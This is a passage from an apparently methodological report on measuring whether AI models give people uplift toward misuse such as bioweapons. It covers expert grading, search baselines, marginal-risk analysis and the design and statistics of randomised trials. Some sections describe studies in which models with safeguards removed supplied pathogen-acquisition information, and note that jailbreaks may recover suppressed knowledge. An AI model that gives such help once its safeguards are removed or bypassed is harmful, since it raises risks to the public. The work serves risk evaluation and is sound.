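If the reviewers approved 80% of the broken texts, the same approval would raise the chance only to 53%.

Using several reviewers makes the result depend less on how strict any one person is, and it provides more evidence. Three approvals at the rates above would raise the chance from 50% to 96% if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so 96% is an upper limit in practice. Reviewers should at least score separately before discussing the output. If the task spans several fields, the panel needs someone from each.

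**Agreement.** The percentage of texts on which experts agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If two reviewers each approve 95% of texts at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that when automated judges rated how helpful replies were in a category called operational misuse, pairs of judges gave the same rating about 91% to 93% of the time, but kappa was only about 0.23 to 0.35. For scores on a scale, a common measure is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the reviewers. Jin and colleagues' experts reached 0.85 on harm, which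 is high. Experts can agree perfectly and still be wrong, which is another reason to include control texts with known errors.

Before reading any answer, reviewers should list the steps the task requires. Otherwise they may miss an omission, because an expert who knows that a seal goes behind the bearing can fill in that step without noticing that the text left it out. Experts are therefore likely to overrate how useful an incomplete answer would be to a novice.

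**Errors graded by their effect.** A count of errors says little, because an answer with nine trivial mistakes may work while an answer with one serious mistake fails. For each error, reviewers should say whether it would stop the user, and they should answer separately for a novice and an expert. The washing machine shows how much the two can differ:

| Fault in the instructions | Effect on an owner | Effect on a technician |
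|---|---|---|
| Wrong name for a type of screw | None | None |
| Bearing one size too large | Loses a few days and orders another | Notices before ordering |
| No figure for tightening the bolts | May strip a thread | Knows the figure |
| No mention of the seal | Machine leaks, and the cause is hard to find | Fits one anyway |
| Method requires opening a drum that is welded shut | Cannot finish | Cannot finish by this method |

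Only the last fault stops both people. A company could truthfully say that the instructions don't work because of the missing seal, and a critic could truthfully reply that any technician would get the machine running. Grading the errors for each kind of user would show that the company and the critic don't disagree about the text.

For some outputs, a test can replace much of the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers can run attack code against an isolated copy of its target and see what happens. They can't responsibly test instructions for a weapon, so they can only predict whether the instructions would work. Each reviewer's estimate of the probability that a stated kind of user would succeed would be more informative than a yes or no.

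## Comparing the output with what a search would have given

An answer can be correct in every step and still add nothing if the user could have found the same steps online. Somebody has to do the search to find out whether that is the case.

### The argument that it is all on the internet

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay that criticises the evidence for banning powerful open-weight models, sets out two principles. The first, substitution, is that a model matters only if it provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. The essay's example is gunpowder, which any encyclopaedia explains. The second is that a lack of information must be a significant part of what stops people. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

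The argument is strongest when it is about what people can do rather than which documents are available. People skilled enough to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure can usually find and read the papers too, and people who can't find the papers would probably fail at the procedure anyway. If so, a model makes little difference to either group. A critic has to show that some people lack the information but could do everything else.

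The size of that group limits the uplift. If 95% of the people who could do everything else already find the information, even a perfect model would raise successes by only about 5%. If only 20% find it, a perfect model could raise successes fivefold. According to the essay, if missing knowledge is 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only that 0.1%. This seems wrong when every step is necessary, because a step that takes little effort can still stop most people. A washing machine owner may need five hours for the bearing and one minute for a hidden clip, but can't get the drum out without knowing about the clip.

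The word "easily" is also vague. A public fact may be in the top search result or in a 1974 conference paper that uses a different name for it. Most tasks need many facts, so small chances of missing one add up, as small error rates do over a procedure. A searcher with an independent 90% chance of finding each of 12 necessary items will find all 12 only 28% of the time, even though every item is public.

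Sometimes the information may not be public. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling the US Congress that certain steps in misusing biology involve knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. He added that the models of the time filled in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. The essay criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the evidence, without which outsiders can't check either statement.

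### What a model can add to public information

A search engine works best for people who know what to type. Someone who has never heard of a drum bearing will search for "washing machine loud rumble" and get advice about levelling the feet. A model may help such people find the right sources. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), volunteers questioned a model about obtaining a historical virus. One reported that the papers it named were often fake but still a good way to start looking. To test for this benefit, researchers could give some searchers a short list of the right technical terms. If those searchers then do as well as the model, its main contribution was supplying the terms.

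A model's output may combine facts published in separate places, such as a torque figure in a manual, a part number in a catalogue and a warning about a seal in a forum post. To test whether the model adds anything by combining them, evaluators can give searchers a folder containing every page they need, mixed with pages they don't. If the searchers still produce a worse procedure than the model, the model is adding something by combining the pages. If they do as well, the difficulty was in finding the pages.

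*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models can build on what a user already knows, which a web page can't do. For example, someone working on a 2011 machine can tell a chatbot the model year and that their only tools are a hammer and a set of spanners. To measure the benefit of tailoring, researchers could give some people the tailored conversation and others a printed general answer from the same model. The comparison needs people with different machines and tools, since a general answer may happen to suit some of them.

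A model can correct a user's misunderstanding in conversation, which a web page can't do. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo may have failed to make a biological weapon partly because its lead scientist missed a basic distinction that ChatGPT readily explains. This is speculation, and the paper says it is an open question how much better models are than search engines at teaching such topics. Better evidence would come from giving people a plan with a planted mistake and comparing how many find it with a model and how many with search. A transcript in which an expert asks good questions can't show this benefit, because the expert made no mistakes to correct.

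**Saving time** is the easiest benefit to measure, and researchers have measured it on harmless tasks. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to use either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Participants took an average of 3.4 minutes per decision with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the model. On the four easy comparisons their accuracy was similar, at 92% and 95%. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023 with a tool that couldn't hold a conversation, so it is probably a poor guide to how much time a current chatbot saves on a harder task.

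David Relman, the microbiologist in the New York Times transcripts, said that a chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. To test whether a model raised options the user hadn't thought of, the user should list every option they can think of before the conversation. Searchers of similar skill then make their own lists, and experts mark which of the model's extra options are workable and missing from the searchers' lists. Without the first list, the user may mistake a forgotten option for a new one.

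Gopal and colleagues and *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* both argue that a model might also make a project look easier and so lead more people to try it. *Propaganda or Science* replies that instructional videos and online forums could create the same impression. Neither side has data. Researchers could test this by asking people how feasible a harmless project seems after an hour with a model or an hour with search, though people who rate it feasible may still never start it.

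### When the model makes things worse

A textbook has been edited, and a search page shows several sources that may disagree, but a chatbot usually gives one confidently worded answer. If that answer is wrong, someone who would have found the correct page by searching can end up worse off for having asked the chatbot.

For the fifth comparison in the same car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues chose one that the model tended to get wrong. Of the people using the search engine, 93% still chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the model. Thirty of the 51 people using the model asked it only one question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and followed it. Everyone who asked four or more questions chose correctly. But no one who saw a wrong answer asked again, and both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so the people using the model apparently didn't notice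 its mistakes.

A second experiment suggests that warnings help. On a similar question, 26% of people chose correctly when the model's answer appeared as plain text, compared with 53% to 58% when the tool highlighted figures in which the model had low confidence.

Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones can still mislead a user who can't recognise them. An average can also hide the damage. If a model helps 30 of 100 people and misleads 20 who would have succeeded without it, the net gain is 10, which doesn't show that the model made a fifth of the users worse off. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the model, but they can separate the questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, as Spatharioti and colleagues did.

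### A paired search test

A fairly cheap way to check whether an answer adds anything is to have a person attempt the same task using only search:

1. Experts list the items the task needs before they see anybody's answer.
2. The organisers choose a searcher whose skill matches that of the person in the threat model, who may know much less than the specialist who obtained the transcript. The searcher must not have seen the model's answer.
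3. The searcher gets the same request, a fixed time and no AI, and notes when each item turns up.
4. An editor puts both answers into the same format without changing their content.
5. Reviewers who don't know which answer is which mark each item as correct, wrong or missing.
6. The organisers record the marks item by item, along with the time each answer took. The model's time includes every failed attempt.

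Suppose the task is to replace a drum bearing, and the experts list 12 items. The searcher finds nine in four hours, all correct. The model gives ten in ten minutes, but two are wrong.

| | Search | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong items | 0 | 2 |
| Missing items | 3 | 2 |
| Time | 4 hours | 10 minutes |

The model is clearly better for an owner with one free afternoon, because four hours of reading would leave no time for the repair. An owner with three free months would hardly notice the time saved, and would do better with nine correct items than with eight correct ones and two that might crack the drum. The verdict therefore depends on whether the person in the threat model is short of time or can't risk errors. Someone planning a serious attack over many months seems closer to the second owner, but a person who would give up after an hour of fruitless searching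 is closer to the first. The searcher should record when they found each item, because if only three had turned up after an hour, the model would look much more useful to someone with little patience.

The time saved also depends on the reader's expertise. A careful novice doesn't know which two items are wrong and has to check all ten. At 20 minutes each, the checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which cuts the saving from almost four hours to half an hour. A technician who spots both errors immediately keeps nearly all of the original saving.

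The totals also don't show how many correct items the model and the searcher had in common, which matters because people can use both a model and a search engine. If the model's eight correct items are all among the searcher's nine, a person with both still has nine. If the eight include the three that the searcher missed, that person can get all 12, which is the complete procedure. The scores are nine and eight in both cases, so the organisers should publish which items each side got right or, if the items are dangerous, at least how many the two sides shared.

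One searcher is also not enough. If five searchers found 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11 items, the model's eight would beat two of them and lose to three, so a company or a critic could get the result it wanted by testing only one. The searchers also have to put in as much effort as the people questioning the model. In an Anthropic study, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's models, after which the company concluded that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with internet access alone. *Propaganda or Science* asks whether the experts also spent 150 hours searching.

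For weapons, the organisers can't send volunteers to collect dangerous material. They would need vetted specialists working under secure conditions, or a proxy task. Specialists would probably search better than the novice in the threat model, which would make the AI model look less useful to a novice than it is.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions: people using search, the model alone, and people using the model. A paired search test covers only the first two. It can show that a transcript contains little that a competent searcher would miss, but measuring what people achieve with the model requires a randomised trial.

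### Choosing the baseline

The open web is only one possible comparison. If the organisers repeat the bearing test with other sources, the same eight correct items can look like a gain or a loss:

| Alternative to the new model | Correct items | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | 9 | −1 |
| Open web and trade manuals | 11 | −3 |
| Hired technician | 12 | −4 |
| Last year's model | 7 | +1 |
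| Best open-weight model | 8 | 0 |

Each row applies to a different question. The open web is a reasonable default for a novice working alone. Specialist literature is a fairer comparison if the person in the threat model could use a university library, as any student can. *Propaganda or Science* asks whether Anthropic's conclusion would still hold if the bad actor also had biology textbooks and journal subscriptions.

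A hired expert will often do better work than a model, but an expert costs money, may ask what the work is for, and can refuse or call the police. A model that is worse than an expert may still help a person who doesn't dare ask one. The comparison should therefore include the chance that the expert would agree to help, which is presumably low if the work is for a weapon.

Comparing a new model with an older one shows what a single release changes. Comparing the new model with an open-weight model shows what a company could prevent by restricting its own product, since the company can't withdraw a model people have already downloaded. But an open-weight model is a fair baseline only if the person in the threat model could find it, run it and get a useful answer from it.

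### A baseline that moves

Until recently, researchers could give a control arm a search engine and assume that its members had no AI. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, show how quickly that changed. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in what people search for can't explain the results. The number of countries where Google showed AI-written answers rose from 7 to 229, and the share of queries that produced one in the United States rose from 42% to 67%.

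Exposure to AI answers also varied with the place, the topic and the wording. In 2025, Google still showed no AI answers in France or Turkey. Worldwide, 60% of queries phrased as questions produced an AI answer, compared with 12% of searches for a particular website. For queries about Covid, the share rose from 1% to 66% in a year. Two control arms with the same instructions could therefore get very different amounts of AI help if one is in Paris and the other in Boston, or if one types questions and the other keywords. Aral and colleagues sampled ordinary searches, so their figures don't show how often AI answers appear for questions about weapons.

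AI answers in the control arm make a chatbot's uplift look smaller. Suppose 40% of people succeed at a task with an older search engine that returns only links, 50% succeed with a newer one that adds AI answers, and 60% succeed with a chatbot. The measured uplift would be 20 percentage points in a trial that used the older search engine as the control, and 10 in a trial that used the newer one. Someone comparing the two trials might conclude that chatbots had become less helpful, even though the only change was the addition of AI answers to the control arm.

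Researchers can hide the AI answers in search results. Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 and used a browser extension to hide Google's AI answers from a randomly chosen group. The answers reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8%, but people who saw them did not report finding information any more easily. An uplift trial could compare chatbot users with two groups, one using search with the AI answers hidden and the other using ordinary search. The first comparison would measure uplift over search without AI answers, and the second would measure what a chatbot adds to the search people already have. Hiding the answers doesn't remove all AI content, though, because some of the remaining pages will be AI-written.

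Open-weight models also change the baseline, because anyone can download them. As they approach the best closed models, each new closed model adds less to what is already available, even if open and closed models together have greatly increased what a novice can do compared with web search alone.

The earlier example of five models that each added one percentage point showed how small increases over a predecessor can build up. A company is especially likely to miss the total if it acts only on large changes. Suppose it treats a doubling of the success rate as material. With web search alone, 4% of novices succeed, and each of four successive models raises the rate by half:

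4% → 6% → 9% → 13.5% → 20.25%

No model doubles the previous model's rate, so the company never reports a material increase, even though the rate has risen fivefold overall. Small trials make this worse, because a rise from 4% to 6% is far harder to detect than a rise from 4% to 20%. A developer can avoid the problem by also comparing every new model with the same results from people who worked without AI.

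### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the most systematic case for judging models by what they add. They wrote about open-weight models, but the framework works for any published example. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
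3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, taking both of these into account.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Whether information is already online matters mainly for steps 2 and 4, and the other steps can change the verdict. For example, a model that writes perfect scam emails adds little risk if spam filters catch them anyway. Critics of open-weight models often compare them with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a fair comparison requires checking how well the closed models' safeguards work rather than assuming that they do.

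The team applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different type of harm, and found the analysis incomplete in six. It also analysed two types of harm itself. It judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. It judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such pictures with image editors, but open-weight models let people without expertise make them of a specific person, and there were few good defences.

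The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024. It was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it needs redoing for current models.

One of several replies to the framework concerns the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, only that it doesn't demonstrate an added risk by itself. Claiming that the added risk is low would need its own evidence, though it is easy to slip into making that claim. If nobody has run the search comparison, neither the critic nor the company knows how it would come out.

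Another reply, from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is that a comparison made on release day can't settle how much harm a release will cause, because people may later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections. The paper recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

A third reply is that a small addition to a large risk can still be too much. One commenter on the forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* accepts that a few hours of googling could replace what a model provides. But they think the risk of bioterrorism was already unacceptably high, so raising it by something like 20% would be unacceptable too. The 20% is a guess, but the reasoning seems right. A marginal-risk estimate gives the size of the increase, and somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues partly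 accept this, since they say their framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. They add that it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### Two demonstrations from 2023

Two early studies from overlapping teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) show why the comparison group matters. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour class exercise in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots to help them plan how to obtain a virus that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and pointed to published laboratory methods that the researchers said an expert would have chosen, but they missed an important requirement for one of the viruses.

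The exercise had no group without chatbots. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, and the paper relied on what the groups reported at the end of the hour, so it can't distinguish what came from a chatbot from what came from a search. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was qualitative and not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments, and they thought the results worrying enough to publish anyway. That is defensible for a warning, but they also conclude in their abstract that models will make such viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise involved no laboratory work, so it can't support that conclusion. Three more groups with an hour of search and no chatbots would have made it much more informative with little extra effort.

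Gopal and colleagues compared two versions of one model, rather than a model with search alone. They gave 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, the ordinary version of Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B and a version altered to remove its safeguards. The participants had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and could search the web for papers that the models mentioned. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it. They then checked the chat logs against a private list of the information needed.

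The ordinary version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. No participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close, and participants lost a lot of time to facts and citations the models had invented. When the researchers asked the altered version for the missing pieces, it supplied every one, but they knew what to ask and a novice might not.

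This is good evidence that removing a model's safeguards changes what it will say, but not that the model gives uplift over search, because no group had search alone. Kapoor and colleagues graded the study and found no comparison with information on the internet and no analysis of how the safeguards on closed models might fail. In the blog post *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of some of the researchers, liked several things about the paper but thought its aim was unclear. One of the paper's authors, who posts on the forum LessWrong as "a g", conceded that it doesn't really answer whether the open models of the time were worse than internet search.

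Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They don't claim that models provide information people couldn't get otherwise. They argue that models make complex topics easier to understand, that this affects what people do, and that future models will be more capable and make fewer mistakes. The first point is reasonable, since people do use chatbots for things they could have looked up, and models have since improved a great deal. But the hackathon didn't measure how much easier the model made the task, and a prediction that later models would help more than search needed to be tested by comparing people using those models with people who had only search. RAND and OpenAI both included internet-only groups in studies they published in early 2024.

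## Designing a study that measures uplift in people

The fourth question was whether people achieve more with a model than without it. To answer it, researchers compare separate groups of people, some with the model and some (the control arm) without it. Experts can't answer the question by reading the model's output, because a washing machine owner may misread perfect instructions or recover from faulty ones by asking a follow-up question. Watching people use the model isn't enough either, because nobody knows how they would have done without it. The groups are separate because an owner who repairs one machine with search and the next with a chatbot has had practice by the second repair. Most of the design choices below help to keep access to the model the only difference between the groups.

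### Choosing and assigning participants

Participants should resemble the person in the threat model. Real attackers won't enrol, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) on randomised controlled trials, reports this as one of many problems described by 16 people with experience of such studies. Participants who are too expert succeed without the model, and those who know too little fail even with it, so in both cases the measured uplift will be smaller than it would be for people in between. Gupta and colleagues accepted only people within a narrow range of training, and had to invite more than 7,000 to get 527 usable participants.

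Random assignment protects against self-selection. If participants could choose their group, the keener or more skilled ones might choose the one with the model, and that group could then do better even if the model didn't help. But in a small trial, chance alone can produce unequal groups. For example, if 4 of 20 participants have worked in a laboratory, randomly assigning the 20 to two groups of ten will put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that trials with fewer than 500 people first measure everyone's expertise and experience with AI, then randomise within sets of similar people.

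### The three conditions

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people with search, people with the model, and the model alone. Comparing the first two conditions measures uplift, and the third helps explain it. Suppose people with search succeed at a written task 20% of the time, people with the model 45%, and the model alone 70%. The model more than doubles people's success rate, but they still do much worse than the model alone, perhaps because they ask poor questions or overrule correct answers. Uplift could then grow as people learn to use the model, even if the model never changes. If people with the model had also reached 70%, they might have just been copying its answers.

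People with the model should also have search, because a real attacker would have both. If they don't, the study measures the effect of replacing search with a model. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that both groups should use the same interface apart from the AI features, so that nobody mistakes the benefit of a better layout for uplift.

Gupta and colleagues used three groups of people. One planned an attack with search, another planned with the model from the start, and a third planned with search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. They included the third group to test whether a model improves an existing plan. But no group revised its plan with search alone, so any improvement on the second day may have come partly from the extra day's work. A fourth group that did this would have separated the two effects. The missing group matters less for the overall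 verdict, which also required an improvement among people who planned from scratch.

### The proxy task

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe task they expect to require similar skills. However, uplift on the proxy may not predict uplift in making a weapon.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task with 18 numbers, for features such as complexity, required expertise and ease of detection, and using them to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In the worked example, a proxy task with a similarity of 0.78 to the target task has an 88% chance of being valid. However, the parameters used are only illustrative, and they would still give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance. The suggested bar for validity is also low, at a correlation of 0.25,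 which would mean that uplift on the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target task. Vaccaro and colleagues present the method as a starting point that needs testing, but nobody can ethically run the final test, because it would involve a real weapon.

Choosing a proxy therefore depends on expert judgement. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before the study starts, what success on the proxy would imply. That would make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the task unrealistic.

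Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, say a task should be safe, "resolving", representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. Almost nobody can finish a resolving task without the model. If most of the control arm can finish, the model has little room to help. They suggest making a task harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. Ranking resolving above representative seems risky, because researchers who adjust a task until the control arm fails can produce a very large uplift ratio on a task unlike the one in the threat model.

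In a segmented task, people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. Otherwise, someone who fails early provides no information about the later parts. Researchers can also see where the model helps, and moderate gains on each segment can produce a large gain overall. If a task has four segments and a model raises the success rate on each from 50% to 70%, the share of people who complete all four rises from about 6% to 24%, assuming success on each segment is independent of the others.

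### Time, training and incentives

The time allowed should also match the threat model. A two-hour trial mostly measures how fast people can find and absorb information. A three-month trial gives them time to learn from mistakes, but they may also drop out, cheat or receive an updated model. If researchers record when each person finishes, they can report the success rate at several cut-offs. One interviewee complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week.

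Training participants to use the model helps prevent unskilled use from hiding its uplift. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If only the group with the model gets training, the study measures the combined effect of the model and the training, so the control group should get comparable training in search. How much training to give depends on what the researchers want to know. Testing people after a brief introduction shows what current users can do, but a decision about releasing a model for several years also depends on what practised users could do.

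Paying participants for success partly makes up for their lack of an attacker's determination, but it also gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly. A flat fee removes that reason but may leave both groups making little effort. A bonus for success, combined with close supervision, is probably better where researchers can afford it.

### Blinded scoring and registration

Scorers who know which participants had the model may score according to what they expect. Gupta and colleagues hid the groups from their experts, and brought in an extra expert when two scores for the same plan were far apart. Hiding the groups may not be enough if scorers can recognise a chatbot's prose. Researchers can check by asking the scorers to guess who had the model. An objective outcome, such as whether a repaired machine leaks, mostly avoids the problem.

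Participants will know whether they have the model. People who have it may try harder because they expect to succeed. People without it may give up, which makes uplift look larger, or work harder to prove they don't need it, which makes uplift look smaller.

Registering a study means recording the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis before collecting any data. This protects against choosing the most convenient result later. If a model has no effect and a study tests 12 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the study has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A critic could publish only that difference, or a company only the outcomes that showed no difference. Because the plans may be sensitive, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes review and store them securely.

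STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is mainly for benchmark tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. It includes only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but several of its requirements apply equally well to them. Developers should say which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. If they compare a model with people, they should describe who the participants were and how they recruited them and got them to perform well. Developers should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release. STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can still comply with it.

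*Principles and Guidelines* makes 33 recommendations about trials. One of its most useful ideas is to rewrite a finding as a sentence that names the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. The claim "Our model provides no meaningful uplift" includes almost none of these details. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines makes studies better.

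### Safeguards on or off

A study that keeps the model's safeguards in place measures what people can do with the product as released. Removing the safeguards lets researchers measure the model's underlying capability. This is essential for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

If a study with safeguards on finds no uplift, the model may have been unable to help, or it may have been able to help but refused. McCaslin and colleagues point out that publishing results only for protected versions can make models look less dangerous than they would be once someone finds a jailbreak. Finding no uplift with safeguards off is much better evidence that the model can't help, provided the study was large enough.

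The result is impossible to interpret if some people in the model group use the protected version and others use the unprotected one. Suppose 5% of people succeed with search or with the protected version, and 25% succeed with the unprotected version. If half the model group gets each version, about 15% of the group will succeed. A trial designed to detect a rise to 25% could easily miss a rise to 15%, and nobody would know whether the safeguards or gaps in the model's knowledge explained the result.

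A developer's update during a study can change how often the model refuses requests. One interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a public model had begun to refuse far more requests than before and the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers should secure access to a fixed version and record every refusal. If they have the resources, they should run separate groups with safeguards on and off.

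After Gupta and colleagues found uplift for radiological weapons, the developer trained the model further against such requests and updated its filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. This is evidence that the changes worked in normal use, but the model may still have the knowledge, and a jailbreak might recover it.

### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To compare a success rate p₁ without the model with a rate p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

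n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a is 1.96. For 80% power b is 0.84, and for 95% power it is 1.64. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power therefore requires:

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430 people per arm

Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with 95% power requires far fewer:

13.0 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.04 ≈ 76 people per arm

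The number changes with the effect, the power and the significance level:

| Rise in success rate | 80% power, 5% level | 95% power, 5% level | 95% power, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 715 | 1,090 |
| 5% to 15% | 137 | 227 | 347 |
| 5% to 25% | 46 | 76 | 116 |

A trial with 76 people per arm has a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise from 5%, but only about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling. If there is no effect, the trial can usually rule out a fivefold rise but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a doubling would surely be a concern too.

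Many studies are smaller than this. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, which included harmless tasks, had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per arm if split in two. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four don't give the number of participants, and two had only eight or ten people per group. With eight people per group, a pass or fail outcome, and no passes in the control arm, at least five of the eight people with the model would have to pass for an exact test to reach the 5% level. Scores on a scale carry more information than pass or fail, but not enough to make groups of eight reliable.

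Researchers also disagree about the significance level. Vaccaro and colleagues use 5% and recommend lenient corrections for testing many outcomes, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for 0.5% when a study makes a new causal claim, because early false positives could mislead a young field. The stricter level makes sense for headline claims about what AI can do, but it is a poor standard for declaring a model safe because it makes it easier for a company to report that it found no significant uplift. Both papers recommend publishing the estimated effect and its confidence interval, which lets readers apply their own standard.

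### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Suppose 4 of 76 people (5.3%) succeed with search and 6 of 76 (7.9%) succeed with the model. The difference is far from statistically significant. But its 90% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +9 percentage points, so the model may have had no effect, slightly lowered people's success rate or more than doubled it.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest effect they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the model helps by at least that much and the other against the possibility that it harms performance by at least that much. If both tests reject, researchers conclude that the effect lies within the margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval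 lies entirely within the margin.

In the example, the result passes with a margin of 20 points (a fivefold rise from 5%) but fails with a margin of 5 points (a doubling). The company could truthfully say it had ruled out a fivefold effect, but not that the model gave no uplift. If the true success rate were 5% in both groups, the trial would need about 325 people per arm to have an 80% chance of passing with the 5-point margin. A safety decision depends mainly on the upper limit, and testing only that would take about 235 people per arm.

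The registration has to include the margin, because a company that chooses the margin after seeing the data can always find one wide enough to pass.

### How studies go wrong

**Contamination.** Control participants can use a chatbot on their own phones, which is much easier than getting an experimental drug during a medical trial. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without the model and 25% with it, and a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it. The control arm's success rate rises to 9%, so the measured ratio between the arms is 2.8 instead of 5. Signs of contamination include chatbot phrasing in the control arm's work and sudden jumps in its progress.

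The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and a post-study "amnesty" in which people can admit to cheating without penalty. Excluding people who cheated can create a new bias, because they may have been the most determined people in the group. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that the main analysis compare people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did.

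Finding people willing to work without AI is getting harder. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post mainly about engineers' productivity, proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor. This comparison would be easier to run, but it would miss the uplift that earlier models already provided.

**Low motivation** reduces a trial's statistical power. If half of each group gives up early, both success rates roughly halve. The usual signs are short working times, few queries and many dropouts. People with a chatbot may also persist longer because the work is more pleasant. That is real uplift for someone who would otherwise have quit, but it may not apply to a committed attacker.

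A study can miss uplift if its task is too hard or too easy. If nobody in either group succeeds, the study can't show whether the model helps with an easier task. If 90% of the control group succeeds, even a perfect model can raise the success rate only from 90% to 100%. A pilot study can reveal either problem before the main trial. In a ten-person pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that people without AI could mostly complete the task, though experts had helped those who were stuck.

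A study can give partial credit by counting the steps people complete as well as the tasks they finish. Suppose the task has 12 steps, and people complete five on average with search and eight with the model, but nobody finishes. The uplift ratio is 1.6 for steps, but the completion rate doesn't rise. If only a finished product can do harm, the completion rate matters more for today's risk. The extra steps are still a warning, because a better model or a more persistent person might complete the rest. Researchers should report both measures and register one as the main outcome.

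A study tests one route to a harm, so finding no uplift there doesn't rule out uplift on other routes. One interviewee stressed this because studies have to limit the possible routes to be feasible.

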